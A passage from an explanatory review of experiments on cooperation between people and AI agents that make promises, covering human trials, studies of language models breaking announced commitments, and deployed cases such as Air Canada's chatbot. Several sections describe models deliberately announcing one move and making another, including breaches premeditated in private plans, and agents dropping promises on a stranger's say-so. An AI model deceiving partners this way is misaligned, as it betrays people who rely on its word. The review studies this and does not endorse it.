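The opportunity to exploit an agent does not by itself explain why fair agents fared better. They were nearly as safe to exploit as agents that always cooperated, and a selfish student had slightly more reason to defect against them. A student gains 10 points by defecting against an agent that always cooperates, but an average of 12 against one that cooperates nine times in ten, because defecting also protects the student from the agent's occasional defection. To explain the result, a broken promise would have to change how students felt about taking advantage of an agent, for example by making it seem less naive or more like an equal.

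Perfect reliability does not always have this effect. In another prisoner's dilemma experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), when a partner proposed cooperation, committed to it and kept its commitment across trials, about 60% to 80% of people did the same. The share was similar for human and AI partners. People were also more likely to cooperate with these AI partners than with uncooperative ones. So an agent can get people to cooperate without breaking promises, though the experiment did not include an agent that broke only a few.

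The breach rate also depends on the model behind the agent. Wang and colleagues gave the same fair character to four models and had copies of each model play one another. GPT-4 broke the fewest promises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most. A company that copied the fair agent's instructions into another model might get an agent that breaks many more promises. The evidence that frequent breaches go with less cooperation is much stronger than the evidence that rare breaches help.

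## Other experiments with agents that talk

Anwar and Georgalos kept each person with the same agent for a whole match, so people could punish a broken promise or give the agent a second chance.

### One chat before play

The study's 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven matches of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 points. In three of the four groups, people knew that their partner was an AI chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. One of these groups could not chat with it, another could chat for three minutes before each match, and the third could chat for two minutes before every round. People in the fourth group played with each other and also chatted before every round.

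| Partner and chat | People | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in the last three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 55% |
| AI, one chat before each match | 72 | 84% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 80% |

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a single chat raised people's cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one more point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's data, the extra chats raised cooperation between humans by 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats with the AI had little cooperation to restore, since it cooperated in the first round of at least nine matches out of ten and rarely defected first. One chat might not be enough with an agent that sometimes breaks its promises.

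People had good reason to cooperate even without a chat, because the AI mostly played tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, as against grim trigger, always cooperating earns more over an average match than always defecting. Many people in the group without chat defected anyway and earned less as a result. Some seem to have learned from this, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three matches to 52% in the last three.

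Before a match, 98% of the AI's messages stated a rule for the rounds ahead, and 96% threatened to punish defection, so people didn't have to discover the rule for themselves. These messages were closer to "I will cooperate as long as you do" than to "I will split this fairly". Even a completely selfish person who believed them should have cooperated. The result is good evidence that people act on what an AI announces, but it does not show that they were repaying its fairness.

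### Comparing the AI with a human partner

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with a human (p = 0.051). In the last three matches, the gap was only 3 points and could easily have been chance. The published p-values allow a rough equivalence test. Over all matches, the 90% interval runs from about 1 to 16 points more cooperation with the AI, which excludes a machine penalty. In the last three matches, it runs from about 6 points less to 12 points more, so a small penalty is still possible.

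But everyone who chatted with the AI was in Lancaster, while the people who chatted with humans were in Birmingham. The 8-point gap could come from location alone, as the larger gap between Harvard and Nottingham suggests.

The group without chat was also in Birmingham, so the 35-point effect of chatting could also partly reflect location, though it is probably too large for location alone to explain. Within Birmingham, people who chatted with a human cooperated 27 points more than people who played with the silent AI, but these groups differed in partner as well as in chat.

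The AI also behaved better than the human partners. Both players cooperated in 83% of rounds when one was the AI, and in 69% when both were people. People did not penalize the AI, but as with the fair agents of Wang and colleagues, this does not show that they would treat an AI and a human alike if both had the same record.

### Inferring strategies from choices

Two people can cooperate equally often for different reasons, so Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were following. The method starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that people follow one of them but make mistakes at some rate γ. If a person made $n$ choices and $m$ of them fit a strategy, the probability of seeing those choices under that strategy is

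$$(1-\gamma)^m\,\gamma^{\,n-m}.$$

Suppose a partner defects only in the third of five rounds, and the person defects only in the fourth. Tit-for-tat correctly predicts all five of the person's choices, while grim trigger and unconditional cooperation each get one wrong. If people make mistakes 10% of the time, the probability of the five choices is 0.9⁵, or 59%, under tit-for-tat and 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%, under either of the others. The choices are therefore nine times as likely under tit-for-tat. The method then finds the mix of strategies that makes the whole group's choices most likely.

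Anwar and Georgalos used six candidates. One of them, win-stay lose-shift, repeats the player's last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. Another punishes a defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation. They estimated these shares:

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
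| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner. When people could chat with the AI before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, and no one seems to have used tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

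The estimates don't fully support that conclusion. Among people who chatted with the AI before every round, an estimated 54% used grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift or two-round punishment, which are all conditional strategies. The share of unconditional cooperators is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 63%, and its difference from the share in the human group is just short of significance (p = 0.062).

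A more basic difficulty is that every strategy in the table except "always defect" prescribes the same move while both players cooperate, so the others can be told apart only after somebody defects. With chat before every round, only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection, or about five rounds per person, compared with 29% of rounds with human partners. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this, and say their estimates describe which strategies people's play was consistent with, rather than what people would do if cooperation broke down.

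### How seldom the AI defected first

Even those few informative rounds are weak evidence about tolerance, because the person had nearly always defected first. In the group that chatted before every round, the person started 95% of the breakdowns. Based on the published percentages, the AI defected first in only about 20 of 1,260 matches across all three AI groups. An agent that defected in one round out of ten would have defected about 540 times in the same number of rounds.

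With chat before every round, people in the paper's experiment did not punish the AI at all after 68% of its defections, but this is weak evidence that they forgave broken promises. The AI defected first in only about four matches in that group, so most of these defections were probably retaliation for something the person had done. Someone who accepts a punishment and goes back to cooperating is making amends rather than forgiving.

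### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. Players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did kept that promise in 94% to 98% of cases. When a partner defected despite a threat of punishment, players carried out the threat in 50% of cases.

The paper presents this as a finding about its participants, but the figures combine people's messages with the AI's, and the AI wrote almost all of the relevant ones. With chat before every round, 64% of the AI's messages contained a threat, compared with fewer than 2% of people's. The contrast between promises that were usually kept and threats that were often not carried out therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2.

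The group without an AI gives a better measure of how often people keep their promises. When its members committed to cooperating, they failed to do so in the next round about 15% of the time. By comparison, people broke 27% of their promises in Vanberg's experiment, and students broke 45% of their agreements with each other in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. People may keep more promises to a partner they are about to meet again. Even compared with this group, an agent that breaks one promise in ten is about as reliable as a person.

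People also brought up trustworthiness in 12% of their messages to the AI, compared with 2% of their messages to humans, and they discussed the payoffs more often with the AI. They may have been wary of it, but they also had three times as long to write and were replying to long messages about strategy.

### Scripted speech and single rounds

Messages from agents that are not language models can also increase cooperation. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) let a learning program called S# choose from a fixed menu of statements at the start of each round, and tied the statements to what the program was actually going to do. According to Anwar and Georgalos, this roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, raising it to the level people reach with each other. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* recounts that when S# cannot talk, it often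 fails to establish cooperation with people, although it still cooperates well with similar machines. GPT-5.2 had much the same trouble with people when it could not send messages. In both cases the program would have cooperated, but people either did not realise this or did not see what they would lose by defecting.

In Ng's *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*, people played six rounds with the same partner, either an AI or a human. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of people agreed to it or cooperated too, and more than 75% kept their promise. So most people accepted an AI's first offer before they had seen how it played. But a selfish person would also have reason to cooperate at first, because the partner could retaliate in later rounds.

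Anwar and Georgalos report that Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People are highly cooperative with large language models*, found that communication also increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games. Since nobody can retaliate after a single round, the effect of talking cannot come only from threats or from settling on a plan that benefits both players.

Talking also seems to matter more than being a language model. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds with each of three partners, without any communication. The researchers described the partners as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo made every partner's decisions. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48% with either supposed machine. The 48% is close to the 49% that the silent GPT-5.2 received,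 although the payoffs were different.

Jiang and colleagues also report that people were more willing to restore trust after a breakdown when they thought the partner was human, but their measure does not clearly show this. It is the share of rounds between the breakdown and the return to mutual cooperation in which the partner cooperated. A high share could mean that people welcomed the partner's cooperative moves, or equally that they left more of them unanswered before forgiving the partner. The share was 0.44 when people thought the partner was human and 0.36 when they thought it was a language model, so on the second reading people were slower to forgive the supposed human.

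### Why reliable agents did better in repeated play

Wang and colleagues found that students exploited agents that always cooperated. GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated first, yet people who had chatted with it cooperated with it about 85% of the time. Differences in payoffs do not explain this contrast. In the Chinese experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points more than mutual defection, and defecting on a cooperator earned another 10. In the British one, the figures were 13 and 7 points, so the temptation to defect was larger relative to the gain from cooperating, but people defected less often.

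The way participants were matched with partners is a better explanation. Students in China met a new partner every round, so an agent they had cheated could not retaliate. The British participants usually faced the same agent again, and it did retaliate. In the group without chat, it punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, which removed the gain from cheating.

The agents also promised different things. The always-cooperative agents in China cooperated whatever the student had done before, while GPT-5.2 usually said it would cooperate only as long as the person did. An agent can therefore be hard to exploit without breaking a promise, if it makes its promises conditional and remembers what its partner has done. If that is enough to sustain cooperation, designers have little reason to make an agent break promises occasionally. Conditional promises do not help an agent that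 meets a stranger every time, because it has no past behavior to remember.

### After a defection

An experimenter could study tolerance directly by adding randomised broken promises to the British design and continuing the match afterwards, with or without an apology.

*If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2021) describes a similar experiment with a robot. About 500 students in Milan played one round of a prisoner's dilemma online, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The partner cooperated in half of the games. The students then came to the laboratory, where they met their partner, either a PhD student or a small humanoid robot called NAO, and found out whether it had cooperated. They usually then played another round with the same partner.

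If both had cooperated online, the partner made no comment. In all other cases, chance decided whether it did. A partner that had defected on a cooperative student apologised, said it had pressed the wrong button, and promised to be more careful. If the student had defected on a cooperative partner, the partner complained. If both had defected, it expressed disappointment. The next table shows how many students cooperated in the second round:

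| Partner | No comment | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 38% | 63% |
| Human | 56% | 74% |

A few sentences from the robot raised cooperation by 25 points, and the same sentences from a human raised it by 18. Maggioni and Rossignoli conclude that the effect does not depend on who is speaking, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish that. The robot's effect could be anywhere from about 21 points smaller than the human's to 27 points larger.

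The figures also combine apologies with complaints and expressions of disappointment. In about two thirds of cases, the partner had defected on a cooperative student, so the apology probably accounts for much of the effect. All three kinds of comment seemed to help, but the researchers had too few participants to analyse each separately. Any mention of cooperation might have had a similar effect, since it reminds people of what they ought to do.

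The robot made no promise before it defected, and its apology presented the defection as an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues found that people readily overlook a first defection that could be a mistake. An agent that writes "I will split this fairly" and then keeps the money would have a harder time claiming it made a mistake, particularly the second time.

Research on trust in robots supports this concern. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews some of it, reports that apologies, explanations and promises stop restoring people's view of a robot's ability and integrity as its failures add up. It also cites evidence that trust falls especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise it made to repair trust. However, people do not always cooperate with agents they trust. The students in China trusted the always-cooperative agents most and still took advantage of them.

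Another review, *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), says that a single major failure can permanently destroy trust in a machine. In Milan, most students cooperated with the robot after a bad first round if it had commented on that round. But a bad round was not a major failure, since a student who cooperated with a defector lost only the 3 euros they had received for that round.

Whether people should accept an AI's apology depends on what the AI does next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with four language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told the models how the previous round had gone, let them decide whether to apologise, and then asked for their next move. The following figures are for cases in which a model had supposedly defected on a cooperative partner and then apologised:

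| Model | Apologising model cooperates next | Its partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 almost always cooperated after apologizing, while Mistral did so no more than about half the time. Their partners' responses did not match how reliable the apologies were. Copies of Gemini cooperated less than half the time after Gemini apologized, while copies of Claude were more forgiving even though Claude's apologies were less reliable. People who have learned how far to trust one model's apologies could similarly misjudge another model's.

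## Whether language models keep promises in games

The fair agents that Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4 broke about one promise in ten, much like the agent in the opening example. That result comes from one model with one set of instructions in one game. Later experiments tested more models in more games, but the models played with other models instead of people.

### Promises written by the experimenters

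Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. The researchers assigned the models' promises instead of letting the models write them. They told each model what it and the other players had "publicly announced", then asked for its actual move. This let them test every model with every possible combination of announcements. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases.

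Some of these broken promises helped everyone. In one game, three players fish in a lake and may each catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose a model says it will catch two fish and the other players say they will catch four each. The lake will collapse if all three keep their word, because they will catch ten, so everyone gains if the model breaks its word and catches only one.

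Shi and colleagues still count this as a broken promise, but they sort breaches by who gains, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The last column shows how often models committed each kind of breach when they had the chance:

| Kind of breach | Model's own earnings | Group's welfare | Chances taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rise | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rise | Falls | 38.4% |
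| Altruistic | Do not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Do not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

In the public goods game, every profitable breach is selfish. Each player has 5 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5. If five players all announce 5 tokens and give them, each ends with 7.5. If one model gives nothing instead, it ends with 11, a gain of 3.5, while the other four end with 6 each, a combined loss of 6.

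Breach rates in this game ranged from 0% for Qwen3-30B to 83% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. A model that always gives nothing would score 83%, because it would break every promise except an announcement of zero, which was one of six equally common announcements. No model gave more than it had announced, so every broken promise was a promise to give something. GPT-5 broke essentially all of its promises to give something, and the nine models together broke about two thirds of theirs.

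The instructions partly explain these high rates, because they told each model to maximise its own payout, which makes it more like Wang and colleagues' selfish agents than their fair ones. The models were also assigned their promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. By contrast, Vanberg found that people cooperated more after making a promise themselves but hardly more when someone else had made it.

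The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 breaches. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, though the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches look more like pursuing payoffs without reflection than like deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

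### Promises written by the models

In a second paper, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Five copies of the same model played ten rounds together. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's reliability from 1 to 5, and these ratings became part of the next round's prompt.

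The same model could be honest in one game and almost never honest in another:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Restaurant bill that all share equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| One player must volunteer, or all lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
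| Joint project in which the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Claude kept every promise in the joint project, where a player who expects the others to work hard earns the most by working hard too. Keeping a promise there takes no sacrifice, unlike in the public goods game.

The averages for the public goods game also hide large changes over time. The published earnings show how much the agents gave, because each token in the pot raises the group's total earnings by half a token. If players average $\bar g$ tokens each, they earn $5 + 0.5\,\bar g$ on average, so average giving is twice the amount by which earnings exceed 5:

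| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Tokens given, first round | Tokens given, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 became honest but not cooperative, and by the end it was truthfully announcing that it would give almost nothing. Although its final breach rate of 5% is lower than that of the fair agents, a person who matched its contributions would also give almost nothing.

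Claude also became more honest before it gave more. In the second round, it broke only 17% of its announcements but still gave nothing. Its contributions then rose gradually to 2.1 of 5 tokens, while the agents' average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 4.2. By the later rounds, it broke about one announcement in ten, which made it the closest match to the agent in the opening example, although it gave less than half of its tokens.

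Under stranger matching, however, the first round matters most. All three models broke at least 89% of their announcements in that round, and its prompts did not mention later rounds.

A broken announcement can also benefit the other players. In the restaurant game, Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which kept the shared bill down. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 out of a possible 3.00 by cooperating, even though they broke 98% of their announcements. Llama did the opposite of the agent in the opening example.

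### Whether the agents planned to break their word

Shi and colleagues use the private plans to separate premeditated breaches from impulsive ones. An agent that plans to give nothing, announces 5 tokens and then gives nothing has premeditated the breach. If it plans and announces 5 but gives nothing after reading the others' announcements, the breach is impulsive. The premeditation rate is

$$\frac{\text{breaches in which the announcement differed from the plan}}{\text{all breaches}} .$$

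In the public goods game, this rate was above 90% for all three models, but in the volunteering game it was 4.5% for GPT-5.2, which mostly changed its decision after the announcements.

These figures describe what the agents wrote, and the researchers warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. The prompts may also have encouraged planned breaches, because they contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. Before the final choice, they also included a reminder of the agent's plan, which made the plan easier to follow.

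The paper's formula for premeditated breaches also omits a condition stated in its text, that the agent's action must match its plan. If an agent plans to give nothing, announces 5 tokens and gives 2, its breach counts as premeditated under the formula but not under the text. This discrepancy cannot occur when there are only two possible moves.

A human partner would see only the agent's announcement and its move. So people who punish bad intentions, as in Falk and Fischbacher's theory, would have to guess whether the agent had planned to break its word.

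### Apologies, payments and muddled promises

Apologies often contain a new promise, but how well they predict cooperation depends on the model. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, after Claude Opus 4.8 had supposedly defected on a cooperative partner, it cooperated next in only 41% of cases if it did not apologise, and far more often if it did. By contrast, after both players had supposedly defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated in about 49% of cases if it apologised and 94% if it did not.

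A second experiment let models back their apologies by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. If such apologies are more sincere, models that took on points should have cooperated more. After supposedly defecting on a cooperator, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8 of 30, and both cooperated every time they had done so. But Claude cooperated in only 5 of the 14 cases where it took on points, and Mistral in 18 of its 30. The models chose when to apologise and when to take on points, so these figures don't show the effect of either.

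Some broken promises seem to have been mistakes. In the game, Option B meant cooperation and Option A meant defection, but Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A. In one case Claude then chose Option A, which matched its proposal but broke its promise to cooperate. A researcher counting broken promises has to decide which part of such a message is the promise, and a human partner would have the same difficulty.

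### Reasoning and enforceable agreements

Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. They also tested six recent models in one-shot games without announcements. All six consistently defected, with or without reasoning, so these games could not show whether reasoning reduces cooperation.

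The models cooperated more when the rules made it worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to encourage cooperation: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting a mediator choose moves for players who delegate to it, and letting players sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed.

A contract works because, unlike a promise, it changes what players earn. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does,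 so a selfish agent keeps the agreement.

In some experiments, models cooperate even when nothing forces them to. In a 20-token game from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude always cooperated and gave an average of 10 tokens, even though the agents could not communicate. Gemini cooperated in 96% of cases, and Qwen never did. In versions with communication, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. Qwen was the least reliable model in the study, but only slightly less reliable than the fair agents. Some versions also included managers and enforcement, which can make it advantageous to keep a promise.

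### Why one breach rate does not carry over

Even the ranking of models by honesty changes from game to game. In the second experiment by Shi and colleagues, Llama was the most honest of the three models in the fishing game and the least honest in the public goods game. Someone who chose Llama for its honesty in the fishing game would have picked the worst of the three for a group project that depends on promised contributions.

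GPT-5.2's behavior varies just as widely between games. It rarely defected first against people in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its one partner could retaliate. But it broke 97% of its first-round announcements in the public goods game, where it told four others how much it would contribute and had nothing to gain by contributing that amount. Both the game and the partners differed, so it is impossible to tell from these results which mattered more.

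How often a model breaks its promises can depend on its partners, even within one game. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements when it played with copies of itself, but only 21% when it played with four copies of Claude and announced first. It ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both groups, so the rate was lower with Claude mainly because GPT-5.2 more often announced that it would order that dish.

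Agents can also fail to keep promises for reasons that these games leave out. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that, in simulated workplace chats, larger models and reasoning models would drop a promise when anyone told them to, even someone other than the person they had promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent cannot keep because it lacks the ability. This problem does not arise in a public goods game, where an agent can always give the tokens it has promised.

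None of these tests included human partners, so they do not measure how people would respond to the broken promises. The closest stand-in for a trusting person is Llama in the restaurant game, where it tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. A single Llama agent playing with four copies of Claude earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds, though a person might have stopped believing the announcements sooner. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more.

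## How deployed agents differ from laboratory partners

Even in experiments with human participants, the agent plays a game with fixed rules, acts only for itself and disappears when the session ends. Agents in everyday use act for companies or users, run as many copies at once, and deal with people who can stop using them. Researchers have measured some effects of these differences, mainly how blame spreads from one machine to others and how drivers behave around automated cars. For the other effects, one can work out whether they should increase or reduce cooperation, but not by how much.

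### Promises made for a company

After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket date. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

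In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

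Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A more careful company might have won, so the ruling doesn't make every chatbot's promise binding. It is also not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes.

Still, a company may be liable for its agent's promises, so they are not always cheap talk. In the prisoner's dilemma of Anwar and Georgalos, a person who cooperates with an agent that keeps its word nine times in ten earns 27 points a round on average. If the company always made up the 30 points lost to a broken promise, the average would rise to 30, but defecting would still earn 35. In this illustration, liability removes the fear of being cheated but leaves the temptation to exploit the agent. It should therefore raise cooperation among people who hold back out of fear. An experimenter could test this by compensating half of the participants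 whenever the agent breaks its word.

A customer who feels cheated also has to decide whom to blame. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reviews studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them, but blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. Someone who blames the company might keep cooperating with the agent or stop dealing with both. Having a company or user behind the agent can also make people more generous, because people treat machines better when a human receives the earnings.

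### How blame spreads between machines

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had people read a news article about either an algorithm or a person that had wrongly cut a woman's disability benefits in Arkansas. The readers then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. They gave the second algorithm 5.3 and the second person 4.8. Across 13 studies with 3,724 people, an algorithm's failure counted against other algorithms more than a person's failure counted against other people.

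The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that the states' algorithms were built by different contractors and had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.3 to 4.6, close to the 4.5 for a person. In another study, the difference disappeared when a person made the final decision with the algorithm's help.

All of these participants had read about a failure, so the ratings do not show what they would have expected without one. They may have thought algorithms were more error-prone from the start. The result with the contractors counts against this explanation, because it gave people no reason to think better of algorithms in general.

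Manoli and her co-authors studied wrongdoing instead of mistakes. Their participants read about an assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work, or about one who downloaded ordinary software. They then rated how likely the assistant and its whole group were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 720 participants and asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants. The second had 684, gave the assistant a name, and asked about AIs or humans in general. The last column is calculated from the published averages:

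| Wrongdoer and group | Rise in the wrongdoer's rating | Rise in the group's rating | Group's rise relative to wrongdoer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human, human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Named AI, AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Named human, humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first experiment, the groups' ratings rose by amounts that did not differ significantly. In the second, the wrongdoing counted against AIs in general but not humans in general, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Yet even after reading about the bad AI, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally (3.6) than humans in general (4.2). Most participants had met far more humans than AIs, so it makes sense that a single story influenced their opinion of AIs more.

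Both sets of experiments suggest that one agent's broken promise will reduce cooperation with other agents, although neither measured cooperation. Judging one agent by another is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but people may hear mostly about the broken promises. Suppose an agent serves 1,000 customers and breaks its promise to 100 of them. If one in ten cheated customers posts about it, but only one in a hundred satisfied customers does, the public sees ten complaints and nine favourable reports, and an agent that keeps 90% of its promises appears to break more than half of them.

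Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper reporting that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans. Splitting money evenly is such a task, so a broken promise to do so might make people doubt the agent's other abilities too, though that is speculative.

### Leaving instead of punishing

A player in a laboratory game can answer a broken promise by defecting or, in some games, by paying to take money from the offender. A dissatisfied customer can complain or switch to another company, but has no obvious way to make the agent itself suffer for it. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people punish machines for wrongdoing but get less sense of justice from it than from punishing humans. Their later experiments replicated only some of these findings.

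If punishing a machine is unsatisfying, people may not bother, and an observer could mistake this for tolerance. Something similar happens with driverless cars. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in American cities where these cars operate. Ten said they got less angry because the cars do not react to a horn or other signs of anger, while 17 described situations that made them angrier, such as a car getting stuck.

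Regulators can punish a company in ways that its customers cannot. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the regulators cited several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and updated its cars' software. Mistakes by a few cars thus affected the whole fleet, which has no equivalent in an experiment with one agent per person.

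Individual customers mostly just leave. Longoni and her co-authors asked parents how likely they would be to apply for family benefits if they needed them. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely, parents averaged 4.0 after reading about an algorithm's failure and 2.9 after reading about a person's. These were stated intentions, but they suggest that some people avoid a service before its algorithm has done anything to them.

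When people can quit using an agent, those who remain look more tolerant than the original group. Suppose 100 people use the agent in the opening example, and half would stop cooperating after the first broken promise while the other half never would. After ten jobs, about 17 of the intolerant half have not seen a broken promise. If the rest of that half has left, about 67 users remain and all of them cooperate, so the company records a cooperation rate of 100%. In an experiment where nobody can leave, the same 100 people would produce a rate of about 67%. To measure how people respond to a broken promise, the company therefore needs records that include the users who quit.

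### Errors, policies and strategies

When a deployed agent breaks its word, the person often cannot tell whether it malfunctioned, followed a company policy, or reacted to something they did. Moffatt had no way of knowing whether Air Canada's chatbot or the page it linked to gave the airline's real rule. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company would update it.

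In the experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues, people overlooked a first defection more often when it might have been an accident. Those accidents were random, so one did not make the next more likely. But a software error usually recurs in the same circumstances until someone fixes it. Suppose a person thinks a broken promise is equally likely to be a random slip or a lasting fault. If the agent will keep its next promise 90% of the time after a slip, but never with a lasting fault, the overall chance that it keeps that promise is 45%. A person who blames a malfunction may therefore have good reason to stop cooperating, at least until the company says it has fixed the problem.

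People may also interpret a single act as a change of policy. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a San Francisco pedestrian describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He concluded that the company had made its cars more aggressive, and he was right. If a human had been driving, he would more likely have blamed that driver. If people generally see an AI's lapses as deliberate policy, the evidence on human partners predicts that they will be less lenient.

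### How people treat cautious cars

Traffic provides some of the best field evidence on whether people exploit machines, because drivers and pedestrians meet automated cars whether or not they want to. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of cars that are sure to stop, an argument covered in Scientific American. The opinion piece *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from Changing Lanes, argues that fear of injury has always discouraged people from stepping in front of cars, and that robotaxis remove this fear.

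Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for such behaviour in recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cases in which a human driver pulled in ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 in which one pulled in ahead of another human-driven car nearby:

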